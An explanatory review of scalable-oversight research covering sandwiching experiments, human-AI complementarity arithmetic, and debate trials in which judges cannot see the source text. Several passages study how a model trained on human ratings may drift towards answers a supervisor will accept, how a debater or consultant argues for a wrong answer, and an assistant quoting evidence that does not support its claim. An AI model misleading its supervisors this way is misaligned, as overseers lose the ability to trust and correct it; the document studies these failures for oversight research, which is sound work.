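# When sandwiching works: complementary knowledge and tasks split into parts a human can judge

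## What sandwiching is and what it needs from the human and the model

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems in ways that should keep working when the systems outperform their supervisors. Developers need it because they train language models by having people rate or compare answers, then making the preferred kind of answer more common. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. A rater who knows little medicine may give the same mark to sound advice and to advice that only reads well, and training then rewards whatever reads well.

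A remedy is difficult to test because whoever checks whether the supervision worked must know more than the supervisor did. Sandwiching is an experimental design that provides such a check. People who are less able than a model at some task supervise it without expert help, and the result is then scored by experts or against answers that the researchers withheld. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of the supervisors and that of the experts.

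### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), while she worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Her example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness, and Cotra suspected that it could give better advice than the strangers she might otherwise ask on Reddit or Facebook. But by default it continued whatever text it received as a random internet user might. Cotra wanted to know how people who understand less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell when they had got it.

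*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which reports the first experiment on the proposal, recasts the example with non-clinicians as the supervisors. The non-clinicians try to prompt or train a model until it gives only appropriate medical advice. The model has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, but also plenty of outdated and debunked research and uninformed social media writing. The non-clinicians can use the model however they like. For example, they might ask a question in many forms and keep only the answers that are consistent and come with reasonable-sounding evidence. But they may not ask a clinician or consult the medical literature.

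The design has three parties. The non-experts understand the task and try in good faith to do it well, but lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of that knowledge but can't be relied on to apply it. The experts could supervise the model properly, but they stay out of the experiment until the non-experts are satisfied with the model's behaviour. They then compare that behaviour with what a model achieves under their own careful supervision. The comparison also shows whether the non-experts were right to be satisfied. This matters because a method that left them equally confident in good and bad advice would be of little use when no experts are available.

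Training must not use any expert input, including data from experts. A commenter under Cotra's post insisted on this last point, and Cotra agreed, adding that she should have emphasised it more. A company that wanted a good medical product would instead hire the best overseers it could find. The restriction makes sense only as practice for a future where models exceed all human experts and everyone is in the non-clinicians' position.

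In other versions Cotra sketched, people who cannot code would supervise a model that writes short functions, and people who speak only English or only French would supervise a model that translates between the two. In each case, experts first train a model with demonstrations and feedback, and the non-experts then try to match that model's performance without the experts' help.

The original design needs experts who outperform the model, so Cotra suggested substitutes for cases where no one does. If a model picks stocks better than any analyst, researchers could compare ordinary people who have every available tool with analysts who have the same tools. They could also wait a year and check the supervision against how the shares performed. These results are one source of held-out answers, which can replace the experts on questions with a settled answer. Bowman and colleagues consider this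 a relaxation of the original design, because an answer key does not show how well the model could have done under expert supervision.

Sandwiching needs a task on which people agree what counts as better. Someone reviewing Cotra's post about 20 months later remarked that little sandwiching work had followed, and pointed to a limit of the medical example. People broadly agree on the standards for medical advice, but on moral questions experts and non-experts can disagree without either side being mistaken. In those cases, an expert's verdict can't be used to score answers.

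### Choosing a task

Agreement on what counts as better is one requirement among several. By August 2021 discussion of the proposal had produced four criteria for a good project:

- There is an aligned metric, meaning that experts or some other source of ground truth can tell how good the result is.
- The model is narrowly superhuman: it can do better on this task than the people who supervise it.
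- There is headroom on the metric. Obvious methods, such as training on the supervisors' plain ratings, fall short of what the model could do, and they fall short mainly because they train it towards the wrong goal.
- Researchers have a natural plan of attack, a fairly simple method that they expect to do better than the obvious ones.

Researchers can meet the requirement of a superhuman model by recruiting people who lack the relevant training, or by handicapping people who have it with a time limit or a cap on how much they may read. Handicaps are cheap and easy to adjust, but they make the experiment less comparable to work with future systems, whose advantage would remain even without a time limit.

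The person who drew up the list applied it to a sample project. In the project, a model answers questions about a document that nearly fills its context, the text it can process at once, while each supervisor sees only snippets of around 200 tokens, perhaps 150 words. The project scored five out of five for its metric, because people who read the whole document can settle each question. It got three for the superhuman model, because the model's advantage comes partly from restricting supervisors to snippets, and four for the plan, in which one model finds the quotation most likely to support an answer and another learns to check whether a quotation does support it. It got only two for headroom, because a larger model would probably do better on such questions under any supervision, so better results might have little to do with the oversight method.

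### What kind of experiment it is

Cotra expected non-experts to need some mixture of aids: models that explain technical terms or summarise papers, models that give their reasons in simpler language, better training for the human workers, and problems broken down and shared among many people. About a year later John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, classed sandwiching as a whole, not just the last of these aids, as an experiment in problem factorisation, the division of a problem into parts for separate solvers. He saw the division as being between the model, which has expert knowledge, and the human, who has a use for it. For example, the human may need a program written but be unable to code, or need a letter translated but not speak the language.

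A reply to Wentworth rejected this. It defined sandwiching as any testbed in which researchers hold back the ground truth for some domain, let people get the best results they can by any means within stated limits, and then score the results. Under this definition, splitting the problem is one method people can try.

The disagreement affects what a failure would mean. If sandwiching is an experiment in factorisation, a failed run is evidence that knowledge and purpose are hard to separate, whereas if it is a testbed, the failure counts only against the method being tested. The wider definition is better for comparing experiments, since debates, search engines and split tasks can all be put through the same test. Wentworth's version does describe a difficulty in many of them, since the pair must do together what an expert does alone.

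A commenter on Cotra's original post had raised that difficulty with the example of a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract. The owner has a rough idea of what the contract should achieve but no legal training, while the lawyer knows contracts but not what the owner wants. An owner who also knows the law corresponds to the expert in a sandwiching experiment. The commenter argued that people have worked with this arrangement for centuries without finding a good solution, and that the owner with legal knowledge will usually end up with a much better contract. The commenter gave a second example of a product designer who cannot code and an engineer who does not understand what the designer wants. The commenter estimated an 80% chance that nobody would solve the sandwiching problem in a way that carries over between domains without major conceptual progress first.

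The pessimistic moral is that two parties can together hold everything an expert knows and still fail to combine it. This rests on experience rather than measurement, though, and it sets a high standard by comparing the pair with an expert. A lawyer and a client may do far better together than either would alone and still do worse than one person who knows what both of them know. In an experiment, a pair can likewise outperform each of its members without matching an expert.

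### Gains from choosing between answers

The lower standard has an exact form. Take a human and an AI that answer the same questions separately. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, who went on to measure the following quantities, begin with the questions on which exactly one of the two is right. The opportunity, Ω, is the share on which a human answer would correct an error by the AI. The risk, R, is the share on which a human answer would replace a correct one:

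Ω = Pr(human right, AI wrong)

R = Pr(human wrong, AI right)

An oracle, in this setting, is an imaginary chooser that picks a correct answer whenever either party has one. Its accuracy is the oracle ceiling:

oracle ceiling = Pr(AI right) + Ω

If B is the share of questions that both the human and the AI get right, the AI's accuracy is B + R, the human's is B + Ω, and the ceiling is B + R + Ω. The ceiling exceeds the AI's accuracy by Ω and the human's by R, so the oracle's gain over the better party is min(Ω, R).

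Suppose that the AI answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the human 60. If both are right on 50 of them, the human alone is right on 10, the AI alone on 20, and both fail on the remaining 20. The ceiling is 80. If the human's 60 correct answers all fall among the AI's 70, the ceiling is 70, and even a perfect chooser gains nothing from having the human there. Other overlaps are possible with the same two scores:

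| Both right | Human only (Ω) | AI only (R) | Oracle ceiling | Gain over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| 42 | 18 | 28 | 88 | 18 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 | 30 |

The row with 42 shared successes is what we would expect if the human and the model made errors independently. Two accuracy figures therefore barely constrain the possible gain. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches the same conclusion theoretically and gives precise conditions on how human and model errors must correlate before a gain can appear. In its tests on forecasting benchmarks, current models did not naturally meet these conditions, and prompts designed to make their errors less like the human's had limited effect.

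In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why people and AI models make different errors. The first is information asymmetry, where they have different information. For example, a radiologist can talk to the patient, while an AI model has only the scan. The second is capability asymmetry, where they have the same information but process it differently. Hemmer and colleagues tested each in an experiment. In the first, people estimated house prices with suggestions from an AI model. The model had only tabular data, while the people could also see a photograph of the house. In the second, people and AI models classified the same images. Both asymmetries led to teams that outperformed the human alone and the AI alone.

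In sandwiching, the two directions of difference differ in importance. The design guarantees that the model has something the human lacks, so R is large from the start. A text that only the model can read raises R further but adds nothing to Ω. The open question is what the non-expert contributes, and on which items they would be right where a more capable model is wrong.

A high ceiling also doesn't predict how well a real judge will score, because the judge has to decide whom to believe in each disagreement. In the example with 50 shared successes, exactly one party is right on 30 questions. A judge who sides with the right party on 75% of those scores 72.5, slightly more than the AI's 70. At 60%, the judge scores 68, which is worse than the AI alone. The break-even point is two thirds, which the judge can reach by always siding with the AI. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement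 Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a combination to beat both parties. The conditions depend on whether either party can identify and correct the other's errors case by case. A rule based only on the parties' overall accuracy generally cannot do this. In seven clinical case studies, they also found what they call a dominance trap, in which people correct the AI less when it is much the stronger party, and the gain disappears.

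*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working without it, but significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams gained more when the human was better than the AI to begin with, and when the AI was better, human involvement often lowered performance. Sandwiching falls into the second group because, by definition, the model is more capable at the task than the human it works with.

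*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models why the favourable range is narrow. In its model, the AI helps the human once its capability exceeds a threshold, τ_aug, and it is better to leave the human out once the AI's capability exceeds a second threshold, τ_auto. The pair can outperform both the human alone and the AI alone only if τ_aug is lower than τ_auto. As the overlap between the human's information and the AI's grows, τ_aug rises and τ_auto falls, so the range between them shrinks.

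These measurements all require known answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) stresses that one can establish complementarity only after the decisions have been made, and cannot measure it directly while they are being made. A sandwiching experiment has the answers available, but people who later rely on the same method with a more capable model will have to trust that Ω and R have stayed roughly the same.

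### Pooling, and why the judge needs a reason to believe

Choosing works only when somebody already has the answer. Some questions have an answer that neither the human nor the model can reach alone. For example, let X and Y be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The human knows X, the model has Y, and the question is whether the two differ. The answer, written X xor Y, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. If the human knows only that X is 1, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true for the model with Y, so each alone can only guess.

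If they guess independently, at least one of them is right on 75% of questions, so the oracle ceiling is 75%. No judge could get near it, because nothing distinguishes a correct guess from a wrong one. But if the model reports Y truthfully, the human compares the bits and is right every time. Pooling information can therefore exceed the oracle ceiling, which only limits choosing between their answers. Hemmer and colleagues similarly distinguish an inherent component of team performance, which can be credited to the member who was more accurate on a given case, from a collaborative component, where the team's decision is better than either member's own. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) distinguishes complementarity across instances from complementarity within an instance. In its simulations, within-instance complementarity fell as the human and machine shared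 more input features.

Pooling complementary information helps a judge only if the judge has some reason to believe what the other party reports. Suppose the model reports the wrong value of Y. The human compares it with X and gets the wrong answer with complete confidence, because X is compatible with either value of Y and so can't reveal the error. If the model's reports are correct with probability p, the human's answers are also correct with probability p, however carefully the human handles X.

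That reason is hard to find when the other party knows more. Wentworth (2023) argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that a non-expert cannot reliably get expert work out of a model by prompting or feedback, because a non-expert cannot reliably tell expert writing from an imitation. Training can make this worse, because human feedback tends to select for results that look good to the supervisor, as the commenter with the lawyer example warned. Under that pressure, p is not a fixed property of the model, because the reports drift towards whatever the judge accepts.

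Another participant in that discussion objected that many solutions are far easier to check than to find. For example, someone can test in a laboratory whether a proposed room-temperature superconductor works without knowing the theory behind it. Both positions are right about some tasks. In the two-bit example, the judge cannot check Y. If the model had to show where it read Y, and the judge could look at that one place, the judge would have a reason to believe the model's report of Y that does not depend on trusting the model.

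### Splitting the task into parts a person can judge

Looking at one place is a small case of decomposition, which means splitting a task into subtasks whose answers combine into an answer to the whole. One of the replies to the lawyer example relied on it. A business owner who studied the relevant law for a year might write as good a contract as one who already knew it. Nobody has a year to spare, but a huge team of copies of the owner, each thinking briefly about a small piece, might achieve the same. Someone illustrated the idea with house-hunting. One copy of the buyer examines one feature of one neighbourhood, other copies merge such findings into a verdict on the neighbourhood, and the verdicts are merged in turn until there is a decision. The sceptic answered that this assumes problems can be split up in this way.

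The assumption is that the judge is competent to assess each subtask, that the split leaves out nothing that bears on the answer, and that combining correct answers to the parts always gives a correct answer to the whole.

The contract shows how each can fail. An owner who reads it clause by clause can tell whether the delivery date is the agreed one, but not whether a penalty clause would hold up in court, however short the clause is. Even if every clause is in order, the contract may lack one on who pays if a supplier goes bankrupt, and the owner won't find that gap by checking the clauses that are there. Two clauses may also contradict each other even though each is acceptable on its own. The owner might notice the problem with the penalty clause while working through the parts, but not the other two. Those are faults in the split itself, and if the model did the splitting, the owner again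 needs a reason to believe the model.

The person who proposed the project with 200-token snippets acknowledged that it has the same weak points. The search for evidence may miss a passage whose relevance becomes clear only after several steps of reasoning, and a snippet taken out of context can mislead a judge even if the judge reads it correctly. Wentworth doubts that problems in general split cleanly enough for this to be a main strategy.

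Small errors compound even when the split is sound and complete. If an answer depends on twenty necessary steps and the judge has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all twenty right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step it is 82%, and reaching 95% overall would take about 99.7% per step. Repetition helps if the errors are random. If three independent judges, each 95% accurate, vote on every step, the majority is right 99.3% of the time on each step and about 86% of the time on the whole chain. Voting helps little when a step is too hard for all three judges, because they are then likely to make the same mistake.

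## Non-experts who question a chat assistant

In the first sandwiching experiment, non-experts had no help except the model itself. Bowman and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, published it in November 2022 as a baseline for more elaborate methods such as debate. Participants questioned a chat assistant in any way they liked and then chose an answer. They did better with the assistant than either they or the model did alone. The gain could have come from participants' knowledge that the model lacked, or from parts of the task that a person could check, and the experiment's two tests differ on this point.

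### Two tasks that are hard for different reasons

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained on human ratings to be helpful. The participants answered multiple-choice questions with four options from two existing benchmarks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) collects practice questions for school, university and professional exams in 57 subjects, so a layperson often lacks the knowledge to answer them. QuALITY asks about stories and articles of about 5,000 words. Any fluent adult can answer its questions after reading the text, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the participants had only five minutes per question. In *QuALITY*, Pang and colleagues (2021) had found that people under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, so skimming and simple searches are often not enough.

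The data-labelling firm Surge AI recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The model received the whole text at the start on QuALITY, but only what the participant typed on MMLU. A reset button cleared the conversation from the model's context but left it on the participant's screen.

Participants learned the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues accepted this departure from sandwiching because it let participants find out which tactics worked. They also warned participants in the instructions that simply asking the assistant for the answer would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right.

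| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four humans alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Human with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four humans with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model trained on human preferences chose which attempt to base the answer on. The weighted vote combined four participants' answers, weighted by their stated confidence. The expert figure for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, while the one for QuALITY is the measured score of people who read without the five-minute limit.

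On both tasks, participants using the assistant scored on average about ten points higher than the model did with the best prompting method. With only 100 questions per condition, chance could easily shift the assisted averages by two to four points, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### How the participants questioned the assistant

On MMLU, the model supplied facts and the participants combined them. They learned to trust its facts and definitions but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They also found it useful to collect facts before asking for an answer, since an early wrong answer might have biased how they read everything after it.

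One question described a deed that limited later subdivision of farmland to single-family homes on lots of at least two acres, and asked for the legal name of this restriction. The participant asked the model what a negative covenant was, then an affirmative covenant, then a covenant for quiet enjoyment, and finally which of the three a limit on lot size would be. The participant then gave the model the full question in a fresh conversation to see whether it would give the same answer. The model gave the same answer, which was correct.

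Another tactic was to turn each of the four options into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation after each one. The assistant tended not to contradict itself within a conversation, so one mistake often affected its later replies. Resetting removed that influence, and if the assistant then called two options true, the participant knew that something was wrong.

On QuALITY, the model found passages and the participants checked them. Participants typically asked for a quotation that contained the answer, searched the story for it and read the lines around it. When the assistant paraphrased, they could search for a name or an unusual object from its reply. This let them spend their five minutes on a few paragraphs instead of the whole text. The method worked less well for questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, because no single passage contains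 the answer and the assistant was more likely to make things up.

Even on factual questions, participants had to check the assistant's answers. One asked what a space patrolman called Dennis had lost by spending a night in a pleasure palace. The assistant replied that Dennis had let a pirate escape, but the passage it quoted as evidence showed him rereading a letter. When the participant asked whether anyone had mugged Dennis, which was part of another answer option, the assistant said yes but described a space battle. The participant also went through the details of the other options and chose the correct one.

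QuALITY therefore met the second condition for sandwiching, because part of the task was checking a passage, which a non-expert could do. MMLU only appeared to meet it. The participant could split the question about the deed into definitions, but could not check whether the definitions were right.

The voting results fit this account. Without the assistant, voting raised the MMLU score by 8.8 points, presumably because the four people knew different things. With the assistant, it added only 2.6, which suggests that relying on the model had led them to make the same mistakes. On QuALITY, voting added 1.4 points without the assistant and 9.2 with it. Participants who checked passages for themselves apparently made different mistakes, which voting can cancel out.

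### Choosing, pooling or better prompting

The participants might have pooled information with the model, or they might have chosen well between its answers and their own. If human and model errors on MMLU are independent, both are wrong on 0.428 × 0.344 of the questions, or about 15%, so someone who always picked the correct answer when either had it would score about 85%. The same calculation gives 83% for QuALITY. The average participant scored below these levels on both tasks, so choosing could explain the results without any pooling.

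Participants would have to choose skilfully between their own answers and the model's. Under the same assumption, exactly one of the two is right on about 48% of the MMLU questions. To reach 75.4% overall, a participant would have to pick the right answer in 79% of these cases, while someone who always picked the model's answer would be right in 59%.

Independence is only an assumption, however, and the averages are compatible with an oracle ceiling anywhere between 66% and 100% on MMLU. Comparing answers question by question would narrow this range, but it isn't possible because the participants answered different questions with and without the assistant. The assisted vote on QuALITY scored 86.0%, slightly above the 83% ceiling, but this doesn't demonstrate pooling either, because the difference is within sampling error and four people have more correct answers between them than one.

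Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest a simpler explanation for the MMLU result: people answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. They reanalysed the 2022 conversations and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a replication dataset from the same experimenters, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had produced the gain, one might expect longer conversations to go with better answers.

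Rough arithmetic shows how high the simple strategy could score. A person who knows the answer to a share k of the questions, and guesses among four options on the rest, scores k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 57.2% means k is about 43%. If this person instead takes the model's direct answer on the other 57% of questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, the score rises to 75.6%. The real participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since people don't know exactly what they know, and the model probably does worse than usual on questions people can't answer. But the result on MMLU clearly doesn't require any skill in judging the model's arguments.

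The message counts are weaker evidence, because a conversation may be long just because the question is hard. An experiment in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) supports this reading. People's initial answers were right on 54% of the questions they went on to discuss with a model, compared with 77% of those where they only saw the model's answer.

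On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the number of messages and accuracy. The simple strategy would also give only 72% accuracy there, below the actual 76.8%, even if a participant could spend the full five minutes reading and still have time to consult the model. The quotation checks are a likely source of the difference.

Better prompting may also explain some of the gain on both tasks. Bowman and colleagues observed that fairly simple routines seemed to make the model argue for the correct answer more often than it chose that answer in their baseline tests. A program could run some of these routines without a human, for instance by asking the model whether each option is true or false, in a new conversation each time. The 2022 experiment had no automated baseline of this kind, so part of the ten-point gain may reflect how the participants phrased their questions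 rather than what they knew or checked.

### The two participants who outperformed the model

The results exclude one of the five participants on each task. The person excluded from MMLU scored 84% without help, and the person excluded from QuALITY scored 89%, both far above the model. Bowman and colleagues couldn't fully rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested that one was exceptionally good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY.

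The design justifies excluding participants who outperformed the model, because they can't represent a supervisor who knows less than it does. Excluding them also creates a selection effect, which the experimenters acknowledge. Someone who scores 84% without help can gain at most 16 points and could easily lose some, so the exclusions removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

These two were also the participants who could offer the model the most. People who know less are better stand-ins for the supervisors of a superhuman system, but they can also contribute less to the answer. The four who remained on MMLU scored 57%, where guessing would have given them 25%, so they knew a good deal about the exam subjects. That is partly why the experiment met the first condition, complementary information. We can't count on non-experts to meet it when the model knows nearly everything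 they know.

### Confident mistakes

With the assistant, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. The increase was justified on QuALITY, where calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 17 points to 7. On MMLU, where people could check less, calibration error rose from 6 points to 12.

The combined votes on MMLU were far too confident. They reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. These confident answers included about 16 of the 22 mistakes, so a supervisor who rechecked only the doubtful answers would have missed most of the errors.

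In one such exchange, a participant tried to find out which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. The participant used the recommended tactic of asking true-or-false questions and resetting the conversation between them. In one conversation the assistant credited democratic leadership with the most work, and in the next it called the claim about authoritarian leadership false. The participant, who had no other source to consult, chose democratic leadership, but the correct answer was authoritarian. Resets reveal errors that change from one conversation to the next, but not a false claim that the model repeats every time.

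The revealed answers gave participants help that real supervisors wouldn't have. Accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so participants don't seem to have learned much from them. They may still have used the early questions to find out when to trust the assistant. The instructions also told them roughly how reliable it was, which someone supervising a model on questions with no known answers wouldn't be told. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the model had probably seen many in training, whereas oversight matters most on tasks unlike the training data.

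### Later experiments with the same design

Recchia and colleagues ran a similar experiment with questions that participants would know very little about. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The assistant, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, gave a correct direct answer to exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants' instructions included the tactics from 2022.

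The participants were right 55% of the time on their own, barely better than guessing, and 71% of the time after talking to the model. The second score was significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's direct answer. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. Their overall score implies that they gave a wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model's direct answer was right.

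In 40 of the 72 corrections, participants drew contradictions out of the model or worked out the answer from several of its replies. In another 20, the model simply supported the correct answer this time. Questioning could therefore expose errors, but participants lost more by overruling correct answers than they gained by correcting wrong ones.

The missing knowledge is an obvious explanation for the contrast with 2022, but not the only one. These participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and had only four questions to become familiar with the assistant. The earlier group had 100 questions and saw the correct answer after each.

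*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) returned to MMLU with 396 questions, hundreds of online workers and two newer models. GPT-4o was a strong commercial model from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 8B was a much smaller one from Meta. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Ranges cover two versions of the task, one in which people went straight to the chat and one in which they first tried the question alone.

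| Subject | Human alone | GPT-4o alone | Human with GPT-4o | Human alone | Llama alone | Human with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78 | 99 | 90–92 | 81 | 88 | 86–90 |
| High-school maths | 41 | 85 | 70–73 | 45 | 64 | 62–64 |
| College maths | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46–48 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67–73 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 78–79 | 79 | 49 | 72–74 |

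People using GPT-4o did much better in maths and physics than they did alone, but significantly worse than the model alone. The pair scored higher than either the person or the model alone only on moral scenarios, where the two were about equally good, and that difference could be due to chance. With the weaker Llama model, the pair roughly matched the better of the two or scored a little higher in every subject except moral scenarios, where the person alone did best.

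Much of the loss in accuracy with GPT-4o occurred because the human never got a correct answer to judge. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that the model always answered correctly on its own but that the user and model together got wrong. The model gave the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations. Users often asked a related but different question, or left out information that a maths problem needed. The interface prevented them from copying the question into the chat, which made these mistakes more likely. A weak supervisor can thus lower a strong model's accuracy by describing the task badly.

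*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends the design beyond multiple-choice questions. Non-experts guide a model as it writes a software requirements document, and an expert evaluation then measures how closely the document matches what the non-experts wanted.

### Whether the benchmarks still allow a sandwich

According to two second-hand sources, leading models now score higher than human experts on MMLU. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark scores, lists GPT-5.2 at 92.4% and the average human expert at 89.8%. *What Is MMLU?*, a glossary entry by the company Future AGI, reports that leading models all scored above 92% in May 2026 and that errors in the answer key limit scores to about 95%.

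Held-out answers could still replace the experts, but at these scores human help has almost no room to improve accuracy. A model that scores 92% is marked wrong on eight questions in a hundred, perhaps five of them because the answer key is mistaken. Human help could then raise the score by about three points. An experiment would need around 1,000 questions per condition, ten times as many as in 2022, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain.

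QuALITY remains more usable, though its published scores are old. The leaderboard from NYU MLL, a New York University research group, lists human readers at 93.5%. The best system on it scored 83.1% in September 2024, using GPT-4o and a retrieval method, but we can infer little from that about the models of 2026. QuALITY's experts are people with more time, so researchers can maintain the gap by shortening the non-experts' time limit, though this has the usual drawback of such handicaps.

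Researchers can also restore the gap on MMLU by using a weaker model, such as Llama 3.1 8B. But a weaker model makes more of the frequent, inconsistent mistakes that participants caught in 2022, so success with it is less evidence that people can supervise a model whose errors are rare and consistent.

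## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues could search a QuALITY story themselves when they doubted what the assistant told them about it. In experiments on debate, the judge sees the story only briefly or not at all, and relies on two opponents who have read it to expose each other's errors.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of scalable oversight in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. Developers would train the systems to win. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater that makes false claims will lose to an opponent that exposes them, so training the systems to win will also train them to tell the truth.

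Most experiments so far have tested the judging but not the training. Researchers assign the correct answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, let them argue, and compare the judge's choice with an answer key. This is a form of sandwiching in which the judge is the non-expert and the answer key takes the place of the experts.

### How quotations let a judge test claims

A judge who cannot see the story is like the person in the two-bit example, who could not check the bit the model reported. Quotations give the judge a way to check.

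*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an exchange about an alien ship that is carrying a group of people to its masters. The question is whether the ship's main concern is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. The writer defending the bounty hunter answer quotes the ship's warning that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argues that this demand is typical of bounty hunters.

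To test this argument, the judge can first find out whether the quoted words are in the story, which a program can check. In a later experiment, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used software that removed punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and the story, looked for an exact match, and labelled the quotation verified or unverified. The judge can then consider whether the words support the claim. Any fluent reader can see that the ship mentions masters but doesn't say who they are.

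The judge can't see whether a debater has left out a passage that points the other way, so the opponent has to supply it. In this exchange, the opponent quotes the ship's assurance that its masters merely want to question and examine the passengers, and adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Quotations can't prove that something is missing from a story. However, the first debater, who has the whole story and a strong incentive to search it, could disprove the claim by quoting one mention of bounty hunters. If the debater quotes none, the judge has a reason to believe the claim.

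A judge has more reason to believe an unrefuted claim when the opponent is more skilled. Suppose the judge initially thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, nobody can refute a true claim, and the opponent refutes a false one with probability q. An unrefuted claim is then true with probability 1/(2 − q). This probability is 83% if the opponent refutes 80% of false claims, and 67% if the opponent refutes half of them. Without an opponent, q is zero, and the judge learns nothing from the lack of a refutation.

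Debate about a hidden text relies on splitting the task into parts a human can judge. The debaters reduce a long story to a few short passages, and the judge only has to decide what those passages show. The human and the model don't have complementary knowledge here, because the judge hasn't read the story and knows nothing relevant that the debaters don't.

### Short debates that did not help

The first two experiments of this kind on QuALITY found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers read the stories and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for a correct or an incorrect answer, each with one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers who had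 90 seconds with the story and could click on a quotation to jump to its place in the text.

Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. The ranges below cover three ways of selecting the wrong answer.

| What the judge saw for 90 seconds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Story | 62.5–70.2% |
| Story and quotations | 72.3–74.0% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

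The quotations helped the judges, but the arguments did not, and may have lowered their accuracy by a few points. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

One possible reason the arguments hadn't helped was that they didn't respond to each other. The two-turn experiment therefore added counter-arguments, such as the reply about the bounty hunters, and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and the quotations, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% when they read the counter-arguments as well. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage judges to abstain if unsure, the arguments still made no significant difference.

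### Human debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got the first positive result on these questions. They used hard QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories and didn't let the judges see the stories at all. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's student debate team.

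In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be certified quotations. The judge could ask questions, and had to state a probability for each answer and choose whether to continue. A judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. The first term rewards honest probabilities, and the second discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story.

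Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, so that judges saw equal amounts of text in both formats. They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a model might learn to argue for whatever the rater will accept.

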